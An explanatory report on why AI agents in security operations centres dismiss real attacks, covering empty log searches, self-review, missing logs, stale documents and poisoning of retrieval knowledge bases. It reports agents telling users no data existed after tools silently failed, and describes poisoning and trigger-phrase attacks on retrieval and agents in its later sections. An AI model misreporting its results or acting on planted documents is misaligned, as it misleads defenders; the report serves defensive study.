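# How retrieval, tools and multiple agents make AI security systems fail, and why assurance frameworks miss it

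## How AI security systems are built and what it means to assure one

A security operations centre is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. In the 2020s these teams began to use language models, AI systems trained to produce text. At first the models summarised threat reports and explained alerts. Later systems investigate alerts and propose a response or carry one out. A model needs documents, logs, security tools and often a second model to check its conclusions for that work, and each of these can introduce new errors.

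### Alerts and the cost of dismissing one

Detectors compare network activity with a set of rules and raise an alert when something matches. The alerts and the underlying logs go into a SIEM (security information and event management system), which analysts can search. An analyst then decides whether to dismiss each alert or escalate it for further investigation, a step called alert triage.

Most alerts are harmless. The people who write detection rules aim for broad coverage, so the rules also fire on legitimate work, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. When a rule matches correctly but the activity has an innocent explanation, analysts call the alert a benign trigger. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps to run an old program.

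In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. Its nine-member security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which a router handled automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. These proportions will vary elsewhere, because an open research network differs from a company's. The researchers also found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, so better triage of alerts would not have helped with those four.

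*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. The survey comes from Dropzone AI, which sells automated investigation.

A missed attack (a real attack judged harmless) usually does more harm than a false alarm (harmless activity judged to be an attack). Nobody may look at a dismissed alert again, so the attack can continue. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) notes that after a miss the attacker keeps access and can steal data or spread to other machines, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. At the Illinois facility, the investigation after a successful attack lasted 53 days on average, whereas Google puts a typical manual alert analysis at 30 minutes. False alarms also take attention away from real attacks, and they become much more harmful once software can shut down a server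 based on a verdict.

### From text-only models to teams of agents

*The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) sorts language-model systems for security into generations, beginning with models that only handled text. An analyst gave the model an alert or a malware report, and the model summarised it or matched it to known attack techniques. The model could not search a log to check its answer. It sometimes gave fluent but false answers, and slightly rewording a question could change the result.

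Tool-using agents came next. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and continues. The action is usually a tool call, a structured request to run a program such as a log search. Tools give the model access to evidence, so it doesn't have to answer from memory. They also let an early mistake grow, because a wrong hypothesis leads to a badly aimed search and the agent then builds on the results.

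The third generation is the multi-agent system, in which several agents with separate roles pass work or messages to one another. Commonly, one agent triages, another investigates and a third verifies the conclusion. In *CORTEX* (Wei and colleagues, 2025), one agent selects a workflow, others fetch evidence and a last one reaches the decision. These systems are meant to divide the labour and give each verdict a second look. According to Vinay, they also introduce new problems, because agents can misread their roles, ask each other for clarification without end, or approve one another's mistakes. Vinay's two later generations, standardised tool interfaces and autonomous pipelines, keep these parts but change how the tools constrain the agents and how much the agents may do unprompted.

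Estimates of how many teams used such systems in 2026 depend on what the survey asked. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. It found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, a category wider than language models. Only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, and 43% used them informally. Agents were less common. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the intelligence company Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams actively used agents, 20% were piloting them and 35% were considering adopting them within two years. Dropzone's figure was higher, with 39% of respondents using AI for autonomous investigations.

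AI security systems can handle a large volume of alerts even where adoption is partial. Google's triage agent had investigated over five million alerts by June 2026, according to *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026). Users' experience has been mixed. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security) describes another SANS survey, of 536 professionals, in which 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. A year earlier, 45% had reported shortcomings, according to *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Infosecurity Magazine).

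### A reference pipeline

Products differ in detail, but a single simplified pipeline contains the parts that most of them share.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Events from computers, networks and cloud accounts | An alert with a time, a machine, a user and the rule that matched |
| Retrieval | A query based on the alert | Related documents and past cases |
| Investigating agent | The alert, the retrieved documents and the results of its tool calls | A proposed verdict with reasons, and sometimes a proposed action |
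| Reviewing agent | The proposed verdict and the evidence for it | Agreement, a different verdict or a request for more evidence |
| Person (optional) | A summary and the proposed action | Approval or refusal |
| Response tool | An action and its target | A changed system, such as a blocked address, and a status message |

Suppose a rule fires because a program on an accounting server ran a disguised command at two in the morning. The model's training data contains nothing about this server. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies local and recent knowledge without retraining the model, by fetching documents related to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. The collection it searches is called the knowledge base, and here it might hold a note that a backup job runs on the server every night at two.

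The investigating agent then checks whether the command really came from the backup job. It can search the SIEM for activity around that time, look up a file in a database of known threats, and trace which program started which. Many systems connect such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data sources. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google was letting customers build their own security agents with MCP. Under MCP, each tool has a defined format for requests and results, which makes calls easier to check and record. However, a correctly formatted call can still search the wrong server or the wrong hour.

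Two commercial agents show how the pipeline works in practice. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that by default starts five minutes after an alert, so that late events can arrive, and takes 60 seconds on average. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and a written explanation. If it initially classifies the alert as low risk, the investigation ends before the evidence-gathering stages. Microsoft documents an agent that either marks an alert as a false positive and resolves it, or leaves the incident open for an analyst. It records its reasons in both cases, but a person has to act only when the verdict is "malicious". Analysts therefore check mistaken escalations routinely, but see mistaken dismissals only if they go back and review resolved alerts.

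Microsoft's agent can also store lessons from analysts' corrections and apply them to similar alerts later, though so far only for email and collaboration alerts. An analyst has to choose to save each lesson. The stored lessons form a small knowledge base that can change the agent's verdicts without changing the underlying model.

### Failures with and without an attacker

An AI system can miss an attack even when the attacker has done nothing to the system itself. In the accounting-server case, the agent might search the wrong hour, find no records and dismiss the alert. This counts as a failure without an attacker because nobody tampered with what the agent read. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents under these conditions, using replayed logs, and the agents still dismissed many real attacks.

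An induced failure is one that someone deliberately causes by shaping the system's inputs. Retrieval poisoning means placing false documents, such as a forged note about a nightly backup job, where a RAG system will retrieve them and treat them as true. Prompt injection means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. Security work is unusually exposed to prompt injection because attackers write part of the evidence, including the names of their files and the wording of their emails.

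The same component can be both a safeguard and a weakness. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) lists prompt injection among the risks of using language models for triage, and names retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a requirement for secure deployment, along with output checks and human review. Retrieval helps prevent invented facts, but it also lets anyone who can write to the knowledge base influence verdicts.

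The two kinds of failure need different tests. A sample of ordinary alerts can show how often an agent makes unprompted mistakes, but little about induced failures, since an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a pipeline handles 1,000 alerts, 50 of which are real attacks. The counts below are invented.

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
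| Real attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless activity | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Miss rate** is the share of real attacks that the pipeline dismisses: 10/50, or 20%.
- **Recall**, or detection rate, is the share it escalates: 40/50, or 80%.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of harmless alerts it escalates: 60/950, or 6.3%.
- **Precision** is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks: 40/100, or 40%.
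- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.53.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because this pipeline is right on 93% of alerts, while a program that dismissed every alert would be right on 95%.

Precision also depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If the miss rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same but only one alert in 10,000 were a real attack, as in the Illinois data, about one escalation in 790 would be a real attack. A benchmark with a large share of attacks can therefore make a system's precision look far better than it would be in practice.

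Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Begimher and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, tested an agent on 794 simulated cases, of which 475 were attacks. It detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of the harmless alerts. They put human analysts at roughly 85–90% and 70–80% on the same two measures, but took those figures from operational records, not the same test cases. Their combined score replaces precision with the rejection rate R and gives the detection rate D nine times the weight: 10 × D × R / (9 × R + D), or about 0.94 for the agent. (The paper prints the formula with D and R swapped in the denominator, which would give 0.75, but its reported scores fit this version.) For the invented counts above, the same formula gives 0.81, while F1 is 0.53.

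Testers also have to decide what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues use "true attack" only for a successful compromise. Tsegai and colleagues also label the scanning that precedes a compromise as attack-related, so they count a dismissed scan as a miss.

### Claim, evidence and argument

Assurance is evidence and an argument that a system will do what is claimed under stated conditions. A claim for the reference pipeline might be that it misses at most 5% of attacks among alerts from cloud accounts, provided outsiders cannot edit the knowledge base. The evidence might be a test on attacks whose correct verdicts are known. The argument is the reasoning for why the test result should hold in daily use.

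To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of attacks, a tester needs at least 59 independent attacks, all of them caught. If the true miss rate were 5%, the system would catch all 59 slightly less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). The Illinois facility recorded 11 successful attacks in the four years of alert data. Few organisations could gather enough real cases, so testers replay or simulate attacks, and they then have to show that these resemble the attacks the system will face.

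Assurance also has to cover the whole pipeline. If an investigating agent and a reviewing agent would each miss 20% of attacks on their own, multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 4%, but only if the reviewer does no worse on the attacks that fooled the investigator. Two agents that share a model and read the same misleading log entry are open to common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent checks fail for the same reason. A human approver adds less protection than it seems if they have a strong automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict without enough checking.

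An assurance framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU's AI Act, is a published standard, law or catalogue that sets out what to check or document about a system. An organisation can meet a framework's requirements without having evidence for a specific claim such as the 5% miss rate. Evidence can also go out of date when someone edits the knowledge base, connects a new tool or widens an agent's permissions, even if the model has not changed.

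## When searches find nothing and the attack is dismissed

An agent can dismiss a real attack because it searched the wrong part of the logs, as in the accounting-server case. Tsegai and colleagues recorded an example in which a scanning program looked for hidden pages on a web server by guessing one page address after another, and one of its requests raised an alert. The agent searched the logs for that exact page address. The scanner had tried it only once, so the search returned only the original alert. Two more agents reviewed the same thin evidence and agreed to dismiss the case. A search for the sender's address would probably have found the rest of the scan.

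### Five methods on the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built the benchmark ALERT-BENCH to measure how often agents dismiss real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded logs, which included a staged attack, through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time and could search for related alerts, follow a user or address through the logs, count alerts, or look for unusual patterns. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert.

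The sample held 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were related to attacks. Scans that guessed page addresses produced 126 of these, and scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for building websites, produced 94. Three more came from scans for network services, and two from an attacker gaining administrator rights.

The researchers ran five common methods on every alert, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model.

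| Method | How it works | Tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 3 × 5 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
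| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models process). It used about 5,000 per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000. All five methods escalated too few alerts, sending between 8.5% and 14.0% to analysts when 18.0% were attack-related.

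The logs contained enough evidence to catch most of the attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods, but only 32 were escalated by all five. Whether an attack was caught therefore depended largely on how the agent investigated it.

### What an empty search is worth

The agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when their searches returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned records and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. On harmless alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, because the agents dismissed nearly all of them anyway. Treating an empty search as a sign of safety therefore gives the right answer on most alerts, and its errors are missed attacks.

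Bayes' rule shows how much an empty search should change the verdict. Suppose that 5% of alerts of some type are attacks, and that a poorly aimed search comes back empty in 60% of attacks and 70% of harmless cases. The chance of an attack after an empty result is then:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.030 / 0.695 ≈ 4.3%

The search has lowered the risk from 5% to 4.3%, which is hardly a reason to close the alert. Now suppose a better search comes back empty in only 5% of attacks, and still in 70% of harmless cases:

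(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.0025 / 0.6675 ≈ 0.4%

Both searches return the same empty list. To tell which kind it ran, the agent needs to estimate how often that search would find nothing during a real attack.

Repeating a weak search does not help much either. Five independent searches of the first kind would lower the risk from 5% to about 2.4%. But if all five cover the same wrong hour, they count as one search, and the risk stays near 4.3%. ReAct's verdicts changed much more. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results.

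In ALERT-BENCH, finding no records gave the agents almost no information about whether an alert was an attack. The agents found no records and dismissed the alert in 211 of 1,125 attack investigations (18.8%) and 937 of 5,110 harmless ones (18.3%). Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals, about the same as their share of the whole sample.

Empty searches are only part of the explanation for missed attacks. The five methods missed attacks 602 times, and in 391 of those cases at least one search had returned records. The correlation between empty searches and missed attacks may also not be causal, because attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise for other reasons.

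### When the search itself has failed

An empty result sometimes means that the tool could not interpret the query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on commercial data services. In one search for people by job level, the term "vp" returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned zero, and the service reported success both times. The study then had twelve models use such services for ordinary tasks. The models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they reported to the user that no matching data existed.

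Listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description reduced the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. These services were not SIEMs, but a log search can fail in the same way if the agent uses a field name or value that the log store does not recognise. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that models' behaviour after a failed call depended almost entirely on whether the tool had signalled the failure, for example with an error or a timeout.

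A search can also return some records and leave out the important ones. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes office agents whose search tool returned at most five results, a limit stated in the tool's description. When five calendar events came back, the model treated them as the complete list and stopped searching. An agent reading logs could make the same mistake if the first page of results held only routine activity.

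### Checking a verdict in the same context

Two of the five methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, had the model review its own verdict while the whole investigation was still in its context, the text it works from. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 reversals, it had retrieved no new records, so it was reinterpreting evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification often reversed correct escalations, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

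Research outside security also gives little reason to trust this kind of review. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when eight reasoning models worked on mathematics problems, their reflections mostly confirmed their first answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections concerned formatting. More specific prompts, which asked why an attempt had failed and what else to try, led to corrections in 43 of 62 cases. But all 62 answers were already wrong, so the experiment could not show how often the same prompts would make a correct answer wrong.

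Moving the review to a fresh session may help a little. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents, programs and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session reached 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh session's score could easily be due to chance.

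### No extra care before closing an alert

A dismissal usually ends the investigation, so it should require at least as much evidence as an escalation. The five methods did not work this way. They made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

Four of the five also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some of that gap is expected, because harmless events often leave fewer related records. Still, an average below one means that ReAct dismissed many alerts without finding any records. Begimher and colleagues argue that a wrong dismissal is more likely than a false alarm to reflect superficial reasoning or invented facts, because the agent must have failed to find or understand the evidence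 of an attack.

### The redesign

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a multi-agent system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It handles an alert as follows:

1. An agent called the Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program without a language model, runs them. It records whether each search found records, found none or failed, in a ledger that the agents can add to but not overwrite.
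3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims, contradictions and missing evidence.
5. A third agent, the Judge, weighs the verdict against the challenge. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a positive innocent explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation. It can also ask for more evidence and start another round, up to a limit of three.

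In one case, the Strategist proposed escalating, with 95% confidence, because there had been seven successful email logins to one account within three minutes. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were attack alerts. AIDA missed 7 of these (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It investigated more before dismissing an alert, with an average of 4.8 tool calls, than before escalating one, with an average of 2.3. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

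### How much of the improvement is real

The debate between agents did not produce the lower miss rate. The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed escalating. These reversals cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but caught none of the missed attacks. The Strategist's proposals had missed only seven attacks before the Judge reviewed them. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never requested a second round.

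Much of the gain may come from the Strategist's instructions, which describe dismissing a real attack as the worse error and tell the agent to try different searches after an empty result. They also say that, for a scan, the alert's contents may be the only evidence. In a smaller test on 300 of the alerts, the Strategist without the other two agents reached an F1 of 0.917. The full system reached 0.952 with more than five times as many tokens, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not run the five older methods with the new instructions, so the tests don't show how much the wording alone contributes.

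The main test also favoured AIDA, because the researchers had designed AIDA after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts. They adjusted its instructions on 170 separate alerts, but those came from the same four-day recording.

A more serious problem is how easy the attacks in this sample are to separate from the harmless activity. Two detection rules, one for a web-server error and one for repeated errors from the same source, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and dismissed everything else would beat AIDA:

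| | AIDA | Escalate on two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts missed | 7 (3.1%) | 5 (2.2%) |
| False alarms | 12 | 0 |
| Alerts escalated | 18.4% | 17.6% |
| F1 | 0.958 | 0.989 |

Nobody should deploy such a program. Ordinary visitors also cause web-server errors on most networks, and the rule only works here because the answers are known. But the comparison means that AIDA's score mostly reflects its willingness to escalate web-server errors. It caught only one of the five attack alerts that did not come from the two large scans. (Three of its seven misses were log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and process number, so no agent could have told them apart from the line alone.)

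The researchers also ran AIDA on a second recording with different attacks and far fewer of them. Of the 337 alerts, 20 were attack alerts, and AIDA caught 19 of them with two false alarms. The one miss was the search for a single page address described earlier. This test is better evidence than the main one that the design works on other data. However, 20 attack alerts are too few for a precise miss rate, and they did not run the five older methods on this recording for comparison.

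### Newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and later models are much more capable. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 in November 2026 on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Working as an agent with tools, Gemini 4 closed 18 of the 46 alerts that showed it part of an attack. One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale also counted the attacks for which Gemini 4 closed every alert. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, 9 disappeared from the analysts' queue in this way. The sample is small and the simulation contained far more attacks than a real company would face, but the failure clearly still occurs in a model newer than GPT-4.1.

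Canale then limited in advance which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went directly to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence that they were harmless. In three simulated runs with these limits and better detection rules, the detectors found 127 attacks. Only 25 of them depended on the model's verdict, and it dismissed none of those. In three new runs, it dismissed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. The safeguard helps mainly because it leaves fewer attacks to the model's judgement.

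Agents look considerably better when a test tells them to reconstruct an attack. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) found that agents recovered 82–88% of the traces that attackers had left in simulated company logs. The researchers work for Legion Security. All 74 scenarios were attacks, so dismissing one was never correct, and the result provides little evidence about triage.

### Missing logs and wrong clocks

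Even a perfectly aimed search will find nothing if the records do not exist. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigations in real organisations, lists reasons for gaps in the records, including faulty filtering or merging of logs, failed collection, sensors that record too little detail, and attackers who cover their tracks. In the earlier calculation, a search of a missing log would come back empty in 100% of attacks and 100% of harmless cases, so the empty result should not change the verdict.

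Gaps in security logs can be large. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents began interrupting log uploads on 2 September 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than two weeks of data were partially lost, affecting products including Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. An AI agent investigating a suspicious sign-in from that period could have received an empty result because the record was missing.

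*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested how well eleven models could work out what an attacker had done when different logs were available. The researchers rebuilt attacks from published threat reports and hid them among normal activity. Across all conditions, the models found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the available logs could prove. The best results were much higher, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finding evidence for 80.3% when it had complete logs.

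The researchers then removed the network logs and kept only those from individual computers. These were still enough to prove 85.3% of the attack actions, down from 97.3% with the full set. Yet 35.5% of the actions that the models' reports had properly supported with the full logs lost that support, even though the remaining logs still contained the proof. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, because the reports also supported other actions for the first time and the overall rate of support barely fell. In one case, support was lost because the agent queried a web-access log that was no longer available and never retrieved the computer's own record of which program had created a malicious file.

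Missing logs also weaken the detectors that raise alerts, and a triage agent can't catch an attack that never raises one. When Canale removed the logs of what programs did while running, one detection method found 28% of attacks, down from 72%.

A wrong clock can make an agent miss records that exist. Suppose an alert is timestamped 02:00, and the agent searches five minutes either side of it. If a file server's clock runs eight minutes slow, its record of the same event will be timestamped 01:52 and fall outside the search. The agent can also miss a correctly timestamped record that arrives after the search has finished.

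Heinzl and Nissl (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of time in intrusion detection, that timestamps from two machines prove which event came first only if they differ by more than the clocks' combined possible error. They cite a 2007 study in which only about 74% of about 8,000 web servers were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Clocks may have improved since, but the review found that current detectors based on provenance graphs, which trace how programs and files affect one another, have no stated limit on clock error. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends accurate timestamps in event logs, ideally to the millisecond. How often clock errors lead agents to dismiss attacks has not been measured.

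### Stale documents

Retrieval can cause the same wrong dismissal by supplying an innocent explanation that is no longer true. In the accounting-server case, the note about the nightly backup might be genuine but out of date, because the organisation moved the backup elsewhere last spring. The agent would then close the alert even though nobody had forged a document.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested genuine but outdated documents in medicine, law, software and platform policy, using only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. Even without an instruction to trust it, a single outdated document made 30% of a Llama model's answers wrong and 37% of a Qwen model's. One outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

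Putting a date on the document barely helped. The researchers gave models the same old text with a current date either before or after the advice had changed, and the answers shifted only slightly. When they also stated when the text had stopped applying, the larger models switched to the right answer almost every time, one of them in all 50 cases. The study did not include security documents, but the result suggests that a knowledge base for alert triage should record when each note expires. Whoever moves the backup job would then also have to update the note.

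## False documents in the knowledge base

The outdated backup note in the accounting-server case was true when someone wrote it. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker forges such a note and words it so that the system retrieves it at the right moment. The attacker doesn't need access to the model.

### How retrieval picks documents

Most RAG systems pick documents by comparing vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

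1. An encoder, a model trained for this purpose, turns every document in the knowledge base into a vector. Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
2. When an alert or question arrives, the encoder turns that into a vector too.
3. The system scores each document by how close its vector is to the query's vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
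4. The system returns the k documents with the highest scores, where k is often a small number such as 3 or 5.
5. The language model reads the query together with these k documents and answers from them.

None of these steps checks whether a document is true. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out two conditions that a false document must meet to change the answer. First, the system has to retrieve it. If s_k is the k-th best score among the genuine documents for a query q, the false document p must satisfy:

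sim(q, p) ≥ s_k

Second, the model has to believe the document, which means giving the attacker's answer after reading it.

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first condition. The system it tests retrieves three rules from a store of 60 that govern military robots. For a command to secure all gates, a false rule scored 0.8436 and came first, ahead of genuine rules at 0.8315 and 0.8215. For a report of an unknown vehicle, the same false rule scored 0.8310 and came third, so the model still received it. It reached the model for 17 of 20 commands, although the simulated attacker knew only the encoder and the general layout of the store, not the commands. The test covered only retrieval, so it does not show how often the false rule changed a decision.

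### The first experiments

Zou and colleagues tested both conditions together on general-knowledge questions. They added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Their simulated attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. The collection's size gives little protection because the retriever selects only a handful of texts for each question.

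Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, did the same to agents that look up past cases before acting. Their false cases made up less than 0.1% of the store and were designed to be retrieved only when a request contained a trigger phrase. When it did, the agents retrieved false cases 82% of the time and took the attacker's chosen action 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%, so the poisoned agents would have passed a test that used only such requests.

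Chen and colleagues tested this attack on driving, question-answering and health-record agents. A security agent could be more exposed, because the alert it uses as a query often includes text the attacker chose, such as a file name.

### False write-ups about vulnerabilities

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested poisoning on agents that analyse software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Defenders use such agents to learn which of their own systems are at risk. The knowledge base held 8,651 security write-ups, which the agent searched by keyword and vector. For each target, the researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes writing one plausible write-up with a false technical claim in it. They counted a claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on something found only in the false write-up.

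The targets included 11 practice challenges, most of them documented mainly in Korean, so the agent had few other sources. In one setting, the researchers gave the agent the false write-up to test whether it would accept the claim. In another, the agent had to find the write-up itself while working on the challenge with its usual tools. Retrieval rarely prevented the attack from working. The false write-up ranked at or near the top of the results when the attack succeeded, and in most failures the agent had read the claim and rejected it.

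With no competing source, Claude adopted the false claim in all five challenges it faced, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine of theirs. In four of the nine, the agent dismissed a real vulnerability. In three, it pursued a route that did not exist or did not work, and in two, it identified the right kind of flaw but reasoned wrongly about it. These 100% rates are a worst case, because the researchers removed correct write-ups where necessary.

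Park and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 real vulnerabilities. The false claims described protections that supposedly made each flaw harmless.

| Vulnerabilities | Evidence available to the model | False claims adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, Log4Shell, Spring4Shell | Extensive coverage in its training data | 0 of 3 |
| React2Shell and flaws in SharePoint, n8n, Oracle EBS, WSUS, OpenSSL and Tika | None, because they became public after its training data ended | 7 of 7 |
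| Redis | No coverage of the flaw, but detailed knowledge of how Redis isolates scripts | 0 of 1 |

Log4Shell and React2Shell both have the maximum severity score of 10, so severity does not explain the difference. An earlier model generation had adopted the Redis claim, which suggests that better models will reject more of these claims. Newer models have already replaced all of those tested, and their training data may well cover the 2025 vulnerabilities, but every model will have to handle vulnerabilities published after its training data ends.

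### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain these results by what the agent could use to refute each claim. They call this the Verification Boundary and divide it into three levels.

| Level | What could refute the claim | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code-verifiable | Source code, settings or other material the agent can inspect | Rejected nearly all false claims |
| 2. Knowledge-verifiable | The model's own knowledge | Varied, with newer models rejecting more |
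| 3. Runtime-dependent | Only facts about outside software or running conditions that the agent can neither inspect nor recall | Adopted nearly all false claims |

The same claim can fall at different levels, depending on what the agent looks at. In one challenge, all three model families adopted a false claim about a database, but an agent working through the full pipeline found code that contradicted it and rejected the claim.

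The boundary describes these results better than it predicts new ones. For the real vulnerabilities, the researchers assigned levels partly by which claims the model had adopted, so the levels were bound to partly match the results. A stronger test would set the levels before running the agents. Some Level 3 claims may also have been refutable, because no agent tried to check the exact software version or run a test.

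Still, the idea carries over to alert triage. In the accounting-server case, an agent can refute a forged note about a backup job by checking which program started the command, but it may have no way to refute a forged report that an unfamiliar web domain belongs to a harmless update service. The AIDA system requires a positive innocent explanation before closing an alert, but that requirement would not help with the forged report, which supplies such an explanation.

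### What reduced the damage

The most effective measure in Park and colleagues' tests was telling the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it could not. In five challenges where the agent had always adopted the false claim, adoption fell to zero or near zero. The agent marked the claim as unverified and went back to the source code. A triage agent may have no source code to check, so it would be left with "unknown", which is safe only if the system then escalates the alert.

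Retrieving several sources also reduced adoption substantially, but only when the knowledge base contained a correct document as well as the false one. Disagreement between sources causes errors even without an attacker. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, sorted models' failures on threat-intelligence tasks by cause. Contradictory knowledge accounted for 35.9% of failures with general-purpose models and 26.4% with specialised security agents, though a single case could have several causes. In one example, conflicting feeds led an agent to blame two criminal groups for the same incident.

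Some defences filter documents before the model reads them. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters. One groups the retrieved documents by similarity and keeps the largest group, another looks for text that copies the question, and the third compares each document with the model's existing knowledge. When GPT-3.5 answered three sets of general questions, the filters cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on the first set, 87% to 14% on the second and 64% to 4% on the third.

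These filters would probably do worse on new threats. If the only document about a domain is false, it will be in the largest group, and the model has no prior knowledge to check it against. TRIS keeps any document it cannot assess.

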